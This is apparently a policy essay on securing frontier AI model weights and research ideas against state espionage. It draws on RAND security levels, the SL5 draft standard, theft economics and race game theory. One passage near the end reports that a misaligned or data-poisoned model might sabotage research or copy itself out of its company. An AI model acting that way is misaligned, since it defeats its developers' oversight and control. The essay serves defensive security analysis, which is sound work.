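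There are reasons to think *d* is low for weights. The owner may never notice the copy, or may stay quiet to avoid worrying customers and investors. A government that learns of the theft may also keep quiet to protect its sources. Holden Triplett, a former FBI official, says that spies usually go uncaught and that companies don't publicise the cases they discover, according to World Journal's *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告*. Antena 3's *Cel mai mare pericol pentru giganții tech nu sunt hackerii*, relaying a CNN report, cites other experts who say much the same. Triplett now sells security advice, as do many others who warn about hidden spies, so they may benefit from the warnings. Randy Watt, another consultant, told Mint after the OpenAI arrest that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he gave no basis for the number.

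Companies have talked freely about distillation, but they have less reason to disclose the theft of model weights. Announcing a ban on thousands of Chinese accounts makes a company look vigilant and strengthens its case for government help. Admitting that its most valuable model had been stolen would do the opposite.

The government may also have become less likely to find thefts. The Trump administration has disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments set up under President Biden to pursue technology theft and breaches of export controls. The strike force had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024, Key4biz reports. The White House says counterintelligence arrests rose by 42% in 2025, though that figure doesn't show how many of them concerned technology. The FBI has also reassigned nearly a quarter of its agents to immigration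 enforcement, according to data obtained by a Democratic senator and cited in The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies*. With fewer people looking for spies, a lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that there are none. The reassignments are also a reason for caution about the comparative standard, because a government that could help companies catch spies may assign its agents to other work.

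Chinese AI companies' use of thousands of false accounts is some evidence against large-scale theft of model weights. A company that had the weights of Claude or GPT could query its own copy as often as it liked, so it would have little reason to maintain those accounts. Chinese intelligence is therefore unlikely to have been stealing each leading model and passing it on to these companies. It could still have stolen one and kept it for its own hackers, since sharing it with a company like DeepSeek would increase the risk of discovery and do little to help the hacking.

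No public case shows an OC5 operation against an AI company. The public cases support the first premise's claim that hostile states want what these companies have. But the claim that those states can mount an OC5 operation to get it is based on what they have done elsewhere and on expert judgement.

### What a theft would be worth to a rival

In a separate 80,000 Hours episode, Luisa Rodriguez says the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and researchers estimate that this difference alone should put China about 13 months behind. Rodriguez attributes much of China's unexpected progress to distillation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank she cites, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, as though Chinese companies had four times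 as many chips.

These figures are consistent if each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings and is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth three and a quarter months. Having four times as many chips is two doublings, so it is worth six and a half months.

But the agreement is somewhat suspect, because if distillation accounts for all the months that China has made up, good engineering accounts for none, and Rodriguez herself credits DeepSeek with getting more out of fewer chips. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation probably accounts for less than half of the 13 months, unless Chinese developers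 have other handicaps that their engineering only offsets.

Stealing the weights of the best American model would close the remaining gap of six and a half months, at least until the next American model appeared. It would also remove the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted American developers to use for safety checks. That lead is already shorter than the one or two years he hoped for.

A stolen training method would stay useful for longer than stolen weights. According to the RAND study of AI know-how, better methods halved the computing power needed for the same performance about every eight months in the years up to 2023. If that rate still holds, a year's worth of secret methods would help as much as having nearly three times as many chips (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8), which would matter a great deal to a country with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power. Ideas may therefore be a better target than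 weights for a state that wants to compete over several years, even though most of the public argument is about weights.

A shortage of chips would still limit what China could do with stolen AI technology. It can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces, and it can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Rodriguez predicts that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and fly home with it. Without enough chips, China could not use a stolen model to serve hundreds of millions of people or run research on a large scale.

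An intelligence service that wanted a hacking tool would need far less computing power, because it could run a few copies against the targets that mattered most. The general lag may also be a poor guide for this use. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) without human help. The developer rated the model comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite this as evidence that China no longer stays safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Anyone can download the Zhipu model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

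This makes the harm in the second premise easier to believe, but it makes theft a smaller part of that harm. A spy who stole Mythos Preview in April would have gained about five months over everyone who waited for Zhipu's model. Those months could still have been very valuable. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software, and a hostile intelligence service with its own copy could have searched for the same weaknesses and exploited them before they were fixed.

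## Whether a company can keep out a leading intelligence service

The argument against relying on companies assumes that they cannot stop an OC5 operation on their own. No public case settles this, so the evidence is what security specialists expect and what a company would need to withstand such an attack.

### How RAND's experts judged the attacks

RAND began its 2024 study with a list of ways to steal a model's weights. It kept a method on the list if it found a successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts knew of uses that weren't public. That left 38 methods in nine groups. Four of the groups cover ordinary digital break-ins, such as those using software flaws or stolen passwords. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI systems, eavesdropping and other unusual routes into networks, physical entry,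 attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff.

The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score represents the likelihood that a single operation of that class could use the method successfully against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. A method counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them required other methods too. A high score for OC5 therefore doesn't measure how likely a state is to steal the weights from a company that has already spent heavily on defence.

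The scores are also less certain than they look. RAND showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each published score is a judgement of the experts' central view rather than an average. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at frontier AI companies, and six were information security specialists in government.

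The experts disagreed most about how to stop the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. RAND doesn't report how many held either view. If SL3 is enough, companies are able to protect the weights, and the only question is whether they will pay for it. If no system is enough, a government project would lose the weights too.

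The experts largely agreed about digital break-ins but disagreed widely about spies, suppliers and physical entry. This disagreement is unfortunate because those are the areas where a foreign intelligence service has its greatest advantage over a criminal gang. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a model cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The most controversial measures were generally those that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most.

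### What SL5 requires

In 2024 RAND concluded that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the SL5 Task Force, has since set out draft requirements for it. This first version, from March 2026, covers only the measures that take longest to put in place. Contributors to the task force include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

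| Area | Main requirements | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | No connection to any outside network; weights kept in separate enclaves that run only approved code | Whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state |
| Buildings | Windowless, shielded rooms modelled on those that hold the most secret American intelligence | Whether a company's certification of its own rooms means much |
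| Chips | AI chips that protect the weights even from the computers they sit in | Chips on sale fall short, and redesigning them takes years |
| Staff | Five grades of vetting and monitoring; at least two people with the highest grade present in secure rooms | Whether private vetting can be good enough |
| Supplies and data | Inspection of hardware and suppliers; screening of all data from outside | No reliable way to detect data that a skilled attacker has tampered with |

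The enclaves rely on a physical limit on how fast data can leave them. This is practical because the results researchers need to take out are usually much smaller than the weights. In a hypothetical case where a company limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second and its model takes up two terabytes (16 million megabits), copying the model out would take 16 million seconds, or about six months. Even an undetected intruder who controlled every computer in the enclave would need that long. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

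RAND also requires independent layers of protection, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer has an even chance of stopping an operation, and the layers fail independently, an operation gets through *n* layers with probability (1/2)ⁿ. That is 25% for two layers, about 6% for four and 0.4% for eight. But a state can try more than once. Ten separate operations would have a 48% chance of at least one success against four layers, and less than 4% against eight.

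Real security layers are rarely so independent. A foreign service that recruits the right administrator may get past several at once, which is why much of the SL5 draft concerns people. Under the draft, even someone with the second-highest clearance could enter a secure room only with an escort.

SL5 also conflicts with selling a model. Customers reach today's models over the internet, but the public can't reach any part of the network that Thiergart and colleagues describe. They designed it mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which would earn more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. RAND thought more research was needed before a company could serve customers from a system that met SL5. For now, a company might hope to protect an unreleased model at SL5, but would probably have to accept weaker protection once it started selling access.

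The draft doesn't estimate costs. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo was the first author of RAND's 2024 study and knows the requirements well, but he doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centres themselves. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, reports that operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres. At that level of spending, tens of billions wouldn't make SL5 unaffordable for the industry.

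Time may be a bigger obstacle. Makers of AI chips have to build in security features before they finish a design, and a company can't quickly add shielding and secure rooms to a finished data centre. IAPS adds that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and sometimes impossible to add later. The task force now aims for a company to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. A company that waits until it is sure of the threat will still need several years to prepare, however much money it has.

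### Where companies stand now

It is fairly clear that no AI company has reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that even the best current practice at frontier developers falls short of it, and expects these developers to automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course. The page is undated, and the institute hosts the task force, which exists to close this gap. But people from the companies work with the task force, and its target of 2028 or 2029 makes sense only if SL5 is still some way off.

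It is much less certain which security levels below SL5 companies have reached. Around the middle of 2025, Nevo looked at what they had promised. Google DeepMind planned to secure models at SL2 if they substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee, let alone a state. OpenAI had made no commitment to any particular security measure for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. This evidence comes from promises rather than inspections, and it is more than a year old. A company may protect its models better than it promises, and it may have good reasons to keep the details from potential attackers.

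More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls protecting weights from the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and lists hardware to enforce that protection as something for researchers to develop. In the same month NIST, the American government's standards agency, published a first draft of its own study of the threats and gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that existing data centre standards don't adequately cover checkpoints, the portable copies of a model's weights that a company saves during training so that it can recover from a failure.

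Companies probably could not reliably stop an OC5 operation today. There is too little evidence to tell which of them could stop a state's more routine attacks.

### Why ideas are harder to guard

Much of SL5 would do little to protect research ideas. At the one megabit per second in the example above, sending out two terabytes of weights would take six months, but sending out a thousand-character description of a new training method would take less than a hundredth of a second.

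Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain such ideas. The specialists they consulted rated the methods that rely on people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, so the difficulty isn't limited to states. An amateur can overhear a conversation at a conference, but a foreign intelligence service can send someone to every conference and piece together what the speakers let slip.

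The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, or dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. One team could know how the company prepares data and another how it trains the model, with neither able to describe the whole process. They think companies could adopt the first two levels of protection with little disruption, and could probably reach the third while operating much as they do now. The fourth and fifth would involve isolated and shielded workplaces, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

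Those restrictions would affect more people than the rules for guarding weights, since anyone who does research has ideas worth stealing. They would also interfere with research, because a scientist who doesn't know what another team has discovered may spend months rediscovering it. A company would still need to guard its weights, because a thief who has a model can work out some of the methods used to make it.

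### What money can't buy

A company with unlimited money could pay for the buildings, the guards and most of the engineering, but some of what it needs is available only to states.

One is secret intelligence about attackers. A government that has broken into a foreign service's computers may learn which companies that service plans to attack and which tools it will use. Companies can buy reports from security firms and hire former intelligence officers, but the reports mainly describe attacks already detected, and the officers' knowledge goes out of date. RAND's appendix gives many examples of states using new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. Companies can make up for some of this missing intelligence by spending money, but probably least for the newest attacks.

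A company also can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues would have every employee complete a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire for applicants for an American security clearance. For the most sensitive posts, the company would also interview applicants and their references, and it would repeat the screening every 13 months. But it could check the answers only against sources that a private employer can lawfully consult. It couldn't ask the FBI whether an applicant's cousin works for a foreign intelligence service, and hiring more investigators wouldn't give it access to secret files. Federal law also bars most private employers from using polygraph tests, which American intelligence agencies give routinely, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues call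 their scheme the strongest feasible private version of government clearance but leave open whether it would be strong enough.

Some equipment is unavailable for a similar reason. The National Security Agency certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the commercial ones in the draft, but only the government and its contractors can use them. The same restriction applies to the Trusted Foundry programme, through which the government obtains chips from manufacturers it has checked. A company could gain access by becoming a contractor, so the obstacle is legal status rather than money.

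A company cannot buy the right to retaliate. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, exempts authorised work by police and intelligence agencies but not victims who hack back. A company can sue an attacker, close its accounts or accuse it publicly, but it can't expel a diplomat or damage the attacker's networks, as a government can. Retaliation rarely keeps out an intruder who has already decided to attack, but the prospect of it may discourage a foreign government from ordering the attack. How much it deters is uncertain, since Chinese agencies and companies have continued to collect American technology despite years of indictments and sanctions.

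Companies lack some of what they need to keep out a leading intelligence service, but the gap is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. It is more in vetting, intelligence, realistic testing and deterrence than in data centres or engineering. A government could provide much of what is missing without taking control of a company.

### Governments lose secrets too

States have also protected secrets poorly, as the thefts of the F-35 plans and of 22 million American personnel records showed. The personnel records, whose theft the government discovered in 2015, included completed SF-86 questionnaires, the forms used to vet people for security clearances. If AI companies adopted a private version of this vetting, each would hold similar admissions about debts, affairs and foreign relatives, which a foreign service could use to choose which employees to approach.

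Even agencies that specialise in secrecy have failed to protect their secrets. RAND's list of severe breaches includes several at American intelligence agencies. In 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and within weeks North Korean hackers had used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. That year WikiLeaks also published tools belonging to the CIA. A jury later convicted a former CIA programmer of leaking them, although he had passed the kind of government vetting that AI companies lack.

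These failures weaken the argument's fifth premise, that a feasible alternative would do better. They don't show that companies can manage alone, because a company has even less reason for confidence if the National Security Agency can't always protect its own weapons.

The three kinds of breach are not equally good evidence of how well a state could protect AI. The personnel agency breach is poor evidence, because the agency was an ordinary department with weak defences and nobody proposes to store model weights there. The F-35 theft is better evidence about regulated contractors than about the state's own secure systems. The thefts from the intelligence agencies are the most troubling, since most plans for protecting AI companies depend on those agencies' help.

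Known breaches can't give us a failure rate either, because we don't hear about the secrets that governments kept or the thefts that nobody has noticed. More usefully, Nevo says that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against a state's top-priority operations. So the American government doesn't have a secure facility ready for these models. It has experience with many of the security measures, such as shielded rooms and staff vetting, but it would have to adapt them to data centres with enormous numbers of chips and researchers who constantly change what runs on them.

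### The cost to research

SL5 would slow research mainly by putting more steps between having an idea and testing it. At most AI companies, a researcher can write code, run it on a model, check the result and change the code within minutes. Thiergart and colleagues would prohibit this interactive work inside the enclaves, where all code would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it ran. Data from outside would go to a separate area for screening. Two enclaves in different cities couldn't exchange large amounts of data over a network, so staff would have to carry it between them on encrypted drives. That could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

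AI safety research could suffer more than research into making AI powerful. Much of it involves trying to make the newest model misbehave or examining the model's internals, and it benefits from many people trying many things. The draft requires work on a model's internals to be done inside the enclaves, under the strictest rules. If a company allowed only 20 people to work directly with its weights, it would have to decide how many of them should be safety researchers, who might lose out to the people building the next product.

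The draft allows some faster ways of working. People could query a model from outside its enclave without access to the weights, and AI systems could run their own experiments on separate, confined machines. RAND also thinks well-designed interfaces would remove much of the conflict between security and productivity. Nobody has run a frontier company under these rules, so estimates of how much they would slow research are guesses.

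We can estimate how large a slowdown would be worth accepting. Suppose American companies start with their lead of six and a half months and Chinese research continues at its present speed. If SL5 slows American research by a fraction *s*, the lead shrinks by *s* months every month and disappears after 6.5/*s* months. That is more than five years if *s* is 10% but less than two if it is 30%, whereas a theft of the newest weights would eliminate the lead at once.

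So a 10% slowdown seems worthwhile to anyone who expects a successful theft within a couple of years, but a 30% slowdown could erase the lead about as fast as theft would. The calculation understates the case for SL5 if Chinese companies depend on distillation, because slower American progress would then slow them down too. It also leaves out the harm a thief could do with a stolen model, which may matter more than the lead.

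Nevo hopes to avoid most of this cost by developing the tools now and using them only when a model becomes important enough. This preparation would slow research very little, and it is hard to see a good argument against it. But it is difficult to know when to switch to SL5. RAND reports that most advanced hacking groups go unnoticed for years, so a spy may already be inside when a company decides to switch. The switch could then take six months, nearly as long as the lead it is meant to protect.

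### What AI changes

RAND classifies attackers by the people, time and money they can devote to an operation, and AI lets them do more with all three. A model that can do the work of an experienced hacker lets ten criminals attempt what once took a much larger team. Zhipu's exploit-building model suggests that this is no longer far off. A company's defences may no longer stop most criminals, even though the criminals' budgets haven't changed. The most capable states probably gain less in relative terms, because they already had the specialists, but they can now attack more targets at once.

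Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. A company can search all of its own source code for flaws, while an outside attacker usually sees only part of it. A frontier developer can also check its software with its newest model before anyone else can use that model. Nevo still expects attackers to benefit sooner. An attacker can try a new tool immediately, while a defender has to test each fix, get it approved and install it without breaking anything people depend on. Leading AI developers may also have billions of lines of code to check.

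In the longer run, AI may help defenders remove whole classes of flaws. Nevo wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop tools that rewrite software in safer forms, and methods of formal verification, which prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. An attacker's model can't find a flaw that the proof has ruled out, however long it searches, but it may still find one in something the specification left out.

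Better software would still leave a company exposed through its staff, suppliers and buildings, and RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't compensate for weakness against another. A foreign service that could no longer hack its way in would have more reason to recruit an employee or tamper with a hardware delivery. AI could help a company notice odd behaviour by an employee, but it couldn't supply the secret records the company needs to vet that person. Cheap AI could therefore make companies much safer from criminals but do far less to protect them from a leading intelligence service.

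AI models can also be a new kind of insider. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a model with the wrong aims, or one that an attacker has tampered with, might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company. A state could try to create such a model by planting harmful material in its training data. The limit on outgoing traffic wouldn't prevent this, because the material would come in with the enormous amounts of data that training requires. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. The danger will grow as companies give models more of their research and security work.

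## Why a company may spend too little on security

A company that could protect its models better still has to decide whether the protection is worth the cost. Normally it compares that cost with what it would lose from a theft itself, and leaves out any losses to other people. Economists call those losses an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river and harms the people downstream.

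The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, argued in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that companies may rationally underinvest in security because cyberattacks have externalities, or effects on people outside the company. Even managers who count everything the company could lose may spend the right amount for its shareholders but too little to protect others. Mitch and colleagues found similar reasoning behind American security rules for chemical plants. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk site, and an attack could hurt them more than it hurt the owner.

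Externalities can also make companies spend too much. If a spy would settle for any leading American model, a company that strengthens its defences may simply divert him to a competitor, which makes the country no safer. The argument that companies underspend therefore depends on the harm to outsiders being large, and that is a judgement about what a stolen model could do.

### The Gordon and Loeb model

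*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives an influential method for calculating how much a firm should spend on security. The method starts with the money the firm would lose in a breach, the probability of an attack, and the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection. Multiplying these gives the expected loss. For example, a firm that would lose $10 million, with a 50% chance of an attack and a 40% chance that the attack succeeds, has an expected loss of $2 million.

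The firm should keep spending on security as long as another dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar. In symbols, it chooses the spending *z* that minimises *S*(*z*)*L* + *z*, where *S*(*z*) is the chance that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent *z*, and *L* is the firm's loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance of an attack. This resembles the earlier sum *pL* + *C* for comparing guardians, but includes only the firm's own losses and costs.

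Gordon and Loeb used two broad families of curves to model how spending reduces the risk. For both, the best amount to spend was never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The firm with an expected loss of $2 million should therefore spend at most about $740,000 and accept the remaining risk. The best amount can be lower than this limit, and for one simple curve it never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

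This result rests on several assumptions:

- Each extra dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before.
- Enough money can bring the risk as close to zero as the firm likes.
- New security has no fixed cost that the firm must pay before it gets any benefit.
- The firm faces a single threat and can't change how likely an attack is.
- The firm is risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of losing $100 million is as bad to it as a certain loss of $1 million.

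The ceiling doesn't hold for every curve that meets these conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves for which the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, it came close to 100%. Spending that much can be best when a firm can eliminate a threat completely for a known sum and each dollar up to that sum reduces the risk by almost the same amount. If the sum is slightly less than the expected loss, the firm should spend the full sum.

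Frontier AI also doesn't fit some of the model's practical assumptions. Gordon and Loeb say that their model isn't meant for "national/public assets" or for losses that could be catastrophic, so it is more useful for predicting what a company will do than for deciding what a country should do. They add that anyone who especially fears large losses should spend more than the amount the model gives. The model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but a foreign intelligence service chooses its targets and may respond to a difficult one by giving up or sending a larger team.

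Fixed costs are another difficulty, because a half-built secure data centre protects nothing. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a large enough fixed cost makes it best to buy no extra security. A company that would lose $4 billion from a theft would never pay $10 billion for a facility to prevent it, but a country that would lose $40 billion should pay if it thinks the theft has a 50% chance of happening.

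For one of Gordon and Loeb's two families of curves, a company also does best to spend nothing on protecting information that is extremely easy to steal, because a modest sum would hardly make it safer. Their example is a firm's plan to sell a business unit, which so many people know about that keeping it secret would cost too much. AI research ideas can be similarly hard to keep secret, which gives a company another reason to spend its money on guarding its weights instead.

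### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a theft is *p*(*z*) = 0.5·exp(−*z*/200), where *z* is spending in millions of dollars. The chance is 50% if the company spends nothing more, and each additional $139 million halves it. A theft would cost the company $4 billion.

When the company has already spent $*z* million, another million dollars reduces its expected loss by 10·exp(−*z*/200) million dollars. The company should stop spending when this reduction falls to $1 million, at *z* = 200·ln 10, or about $461 million. The risk is then 5%. If the public as a whole, including the company, would lose $40 billion, the 10 becomes 100. The public would then want the company to spend about $921 million, which would leave a risk of 0.5%.

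The company has acted sensibly. Its budget is 23% of its own expected loss of $2 billion, and it has removed nine-tenths of the original risk. Spending another $461 million would reduce the public's expected losses by $1.8 billion but the company's by only $180 million.

Now suppose private spending can remove only part of the risk, perhaps because only a government could discover that an employee works for a foreign intelligence service. Let *p*(*z*) = 0.2 + 0.3·exp(−*z*/200). The risk still starts at 50%, but no amount of private spending can bring it below 20%.

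| Case | Whose loss counts | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | The company's ($4 billion) | $461 million | 5% |
| No floor | The public's ($40 billion) | $921 million | 0.5% |
| Floor of 20% | The company's ($4 billion) | $358 million | 25% |
| Floor of 20% | The public's ($40 billion) | $819 million | 20.5% |

With the floor on risk, making the company bear the whole public loss more than doubles its security spending but lowers the risk by only 4.5 percentage points. Even unlimited spending would lower it by only another half a point. Better incentives therefore don't make up for a lack of capacity. Gordon and Loeb note in a footnote that their 37% ceiling still holds with such a floor, so a company can spend the right amount on security and remain badly exposed.

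In this example, the public should be willing to pay up to $7.9 billion for state help that removed the floor. At the public's preferred level of spending, the expected loss and the security budget total about $9.0 billion with the floor and $1.1 billion without it. Correcting the company's incentives while leaving the floor in place would save only about $1.3 billion.

These amounts depend heavily on the size of the floor. If it were 1% instead of 20%, correcting the incentives would be worth more than removing the floor. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anything could stop an OC5 operation, which is in effect a disagreement about how high the floor is.

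### The race between companies

Security takes time as well as money, and a company that delays a model to protect it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to delay. Each cell in the table below gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher ones are better.

| | B delays | B skips the delay |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
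| A skips the delay | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B delays, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by delaying. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by delaying. So A does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both skip and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish calls the problem a "tragedy of the commons" and adds that a few virtuous companies wouldn't solve it, because others would still be insecure.

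If a fine, or the company's own expected loss from theft, lowered the payoff for skipping in the table by more than one point, each company would do better by delaying, whatever the other did.

A smaller change would help only if the companies trusted each other to delay. If the payoff for skipping alone were 2.5 instead of 4, each company would delay if it expected the other to delay, and skip if it expected the other to skip. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game theory tests for AI systems, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Delaying a model for security resembles both, so it isn't clear whether companies need penalties or only reassurance that the others will delay too.

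Repetition can also help, because the same companies release one model after another. Suppose every company responds to a skipped delay by skipping all its later delays. A company that skips first gains one point now and loses one point in each later round, so it should keep delaying if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if the companies can tell who skipped, and outsiders can rarely see how well a company guards its weights.

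*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a more detailed race, in which two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety measures improve at a fixed rate. Once the leading model gets ahead of those measures, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. In an equilibrium, neither company can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

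A company would usually lose part of its lead in a theft rather than all its future profits, so in this model the risk of theft gives companies less reason for restraint than an equally likely disaster would. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that companies care only about their own profits, and note that restraint would be easier if companies counted harm to society. An agreement to delay would therefore solve only part of the incentive problem, because it would let companies pay for the security they want for themselves, which may be less than the public wants.

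*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses to make its AI safer loses ground. This is too pessimistic about pauses for security, because a pause that prevents a theft also holds back the rival. The more a country cares about staying ahead, the more such a pause is worth to it. The American government may therefore have a stronger reason to want the delay than a company whose closest competitors are also American.

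Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such races in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Players competed in pairs, and the analysis covers the later choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose a safe step or an unsafe one that went one and a half times as far and paid more right away. Unsafe steps raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

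People in the 60% and 90% groups chose the unsafe step about equally often. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and they also tended to choose it more when they fell behind. The researchers had not planned this second analysis, and players in a short game may behave differently from companies with boards and lawyers. But if companies respond in the same way, raising the cost of a theft may influence them less than evidence that their rivals are being careful.

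Mitch and colleagues cite press coverage from March 2024 in which former employees of AI companies said the companies were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow progress. This evidence is old, and people who left unhappy may be more willing to talk. Mitch and colleagues also spoke to relatively few people then working at the companies.

Company staff took part in RAND's 2024 study of model weights and in the SL5 draft, and both documents treat slower research as a drawback of strong protection. The conflict between security and speed is therefore well known inside the companies, but that doesn't show how often they choose speed over security.

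### The reply that weights are a company's most valuable asset

One objection is that an AI company already has excellent reasons to protect its weights, because its business depends on them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, says that for many providers the trained model is the entire product. A competitor with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the training. On this view, the company and the public both want to prevent the model's theft, so the government has little to correct.

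A company's own interest can lead it to do a good deal about security. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, with no statute setting its size. In the invented example without a floor, the company's own interest achieved about 90% of the risk reduction the public wanted. A company may even have more to lose from a theft than the public does. If a thief used a stolen office assistant to offer a cheaper service, some of the developer's lost profit would be a saving for its customers.

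How much a company loses when its model is stolen depends on what the thief does with it. A competitor who sells access to the model takes customers away. A foreign intelligence service that uses it to find weaknesses in American power grids or plan military operations doesn't compete for the company's customers, and has every reason to keep the theft secret. So the thief with the greatest power to harm the country may do little damage to the company's business.

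Rising running costs could widen this difference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training stops getting more expensive but running a model costs a hundred times as much. A competitor that stole the weights to serve a mass market would still have to pay most of the total cost, so the weights would be worth much less to it. An intelligence service that needed only a few copies could probably afford to run them. The company would then have less to fear from commercial theft, but the danger from military use could remain.

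A company also bears little of the harm if a stolen model spreads to criminals or terrorists. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could redistribute a model widely without its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to release their models safely. If criminals used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients would suffer most of the damage. The developer might face lawsuits or lose business, but only if someone could trace the attack to its model.

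The gap between what a theft would cost the company and the harm it could do to the public may be widest for a model the company has retired. The theft would cost the company few sales, because customers have moved to better models. But if the model could help someone build a weapon when it was new, it still can. The company could delete the weights, but if it keeps them for research, it has to keep paying to guard a model that no longer earns it anything.

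## The case that market discipline is enough

A company that counts only its own losses will protect its models less well than the public would like. Defenders of private governance reply that market discipline adds to those losses, so careless security hurts the company even without a government rule. In 2026, though, most of these defenders were arguing against government ownership of AI companies, and spies were not their main concern.

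### What the defenders argue

In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made one of the fullest cases for this view in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials were discussing partnerships that might include shares. Thierer sees competition as a way to find out what works. Since nobody knows in advance which designs or firms will succeed, he would rather let many companies try and some fail than have officials choose. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago, and he thinks licences and long reviews would make such newcomers rarer.

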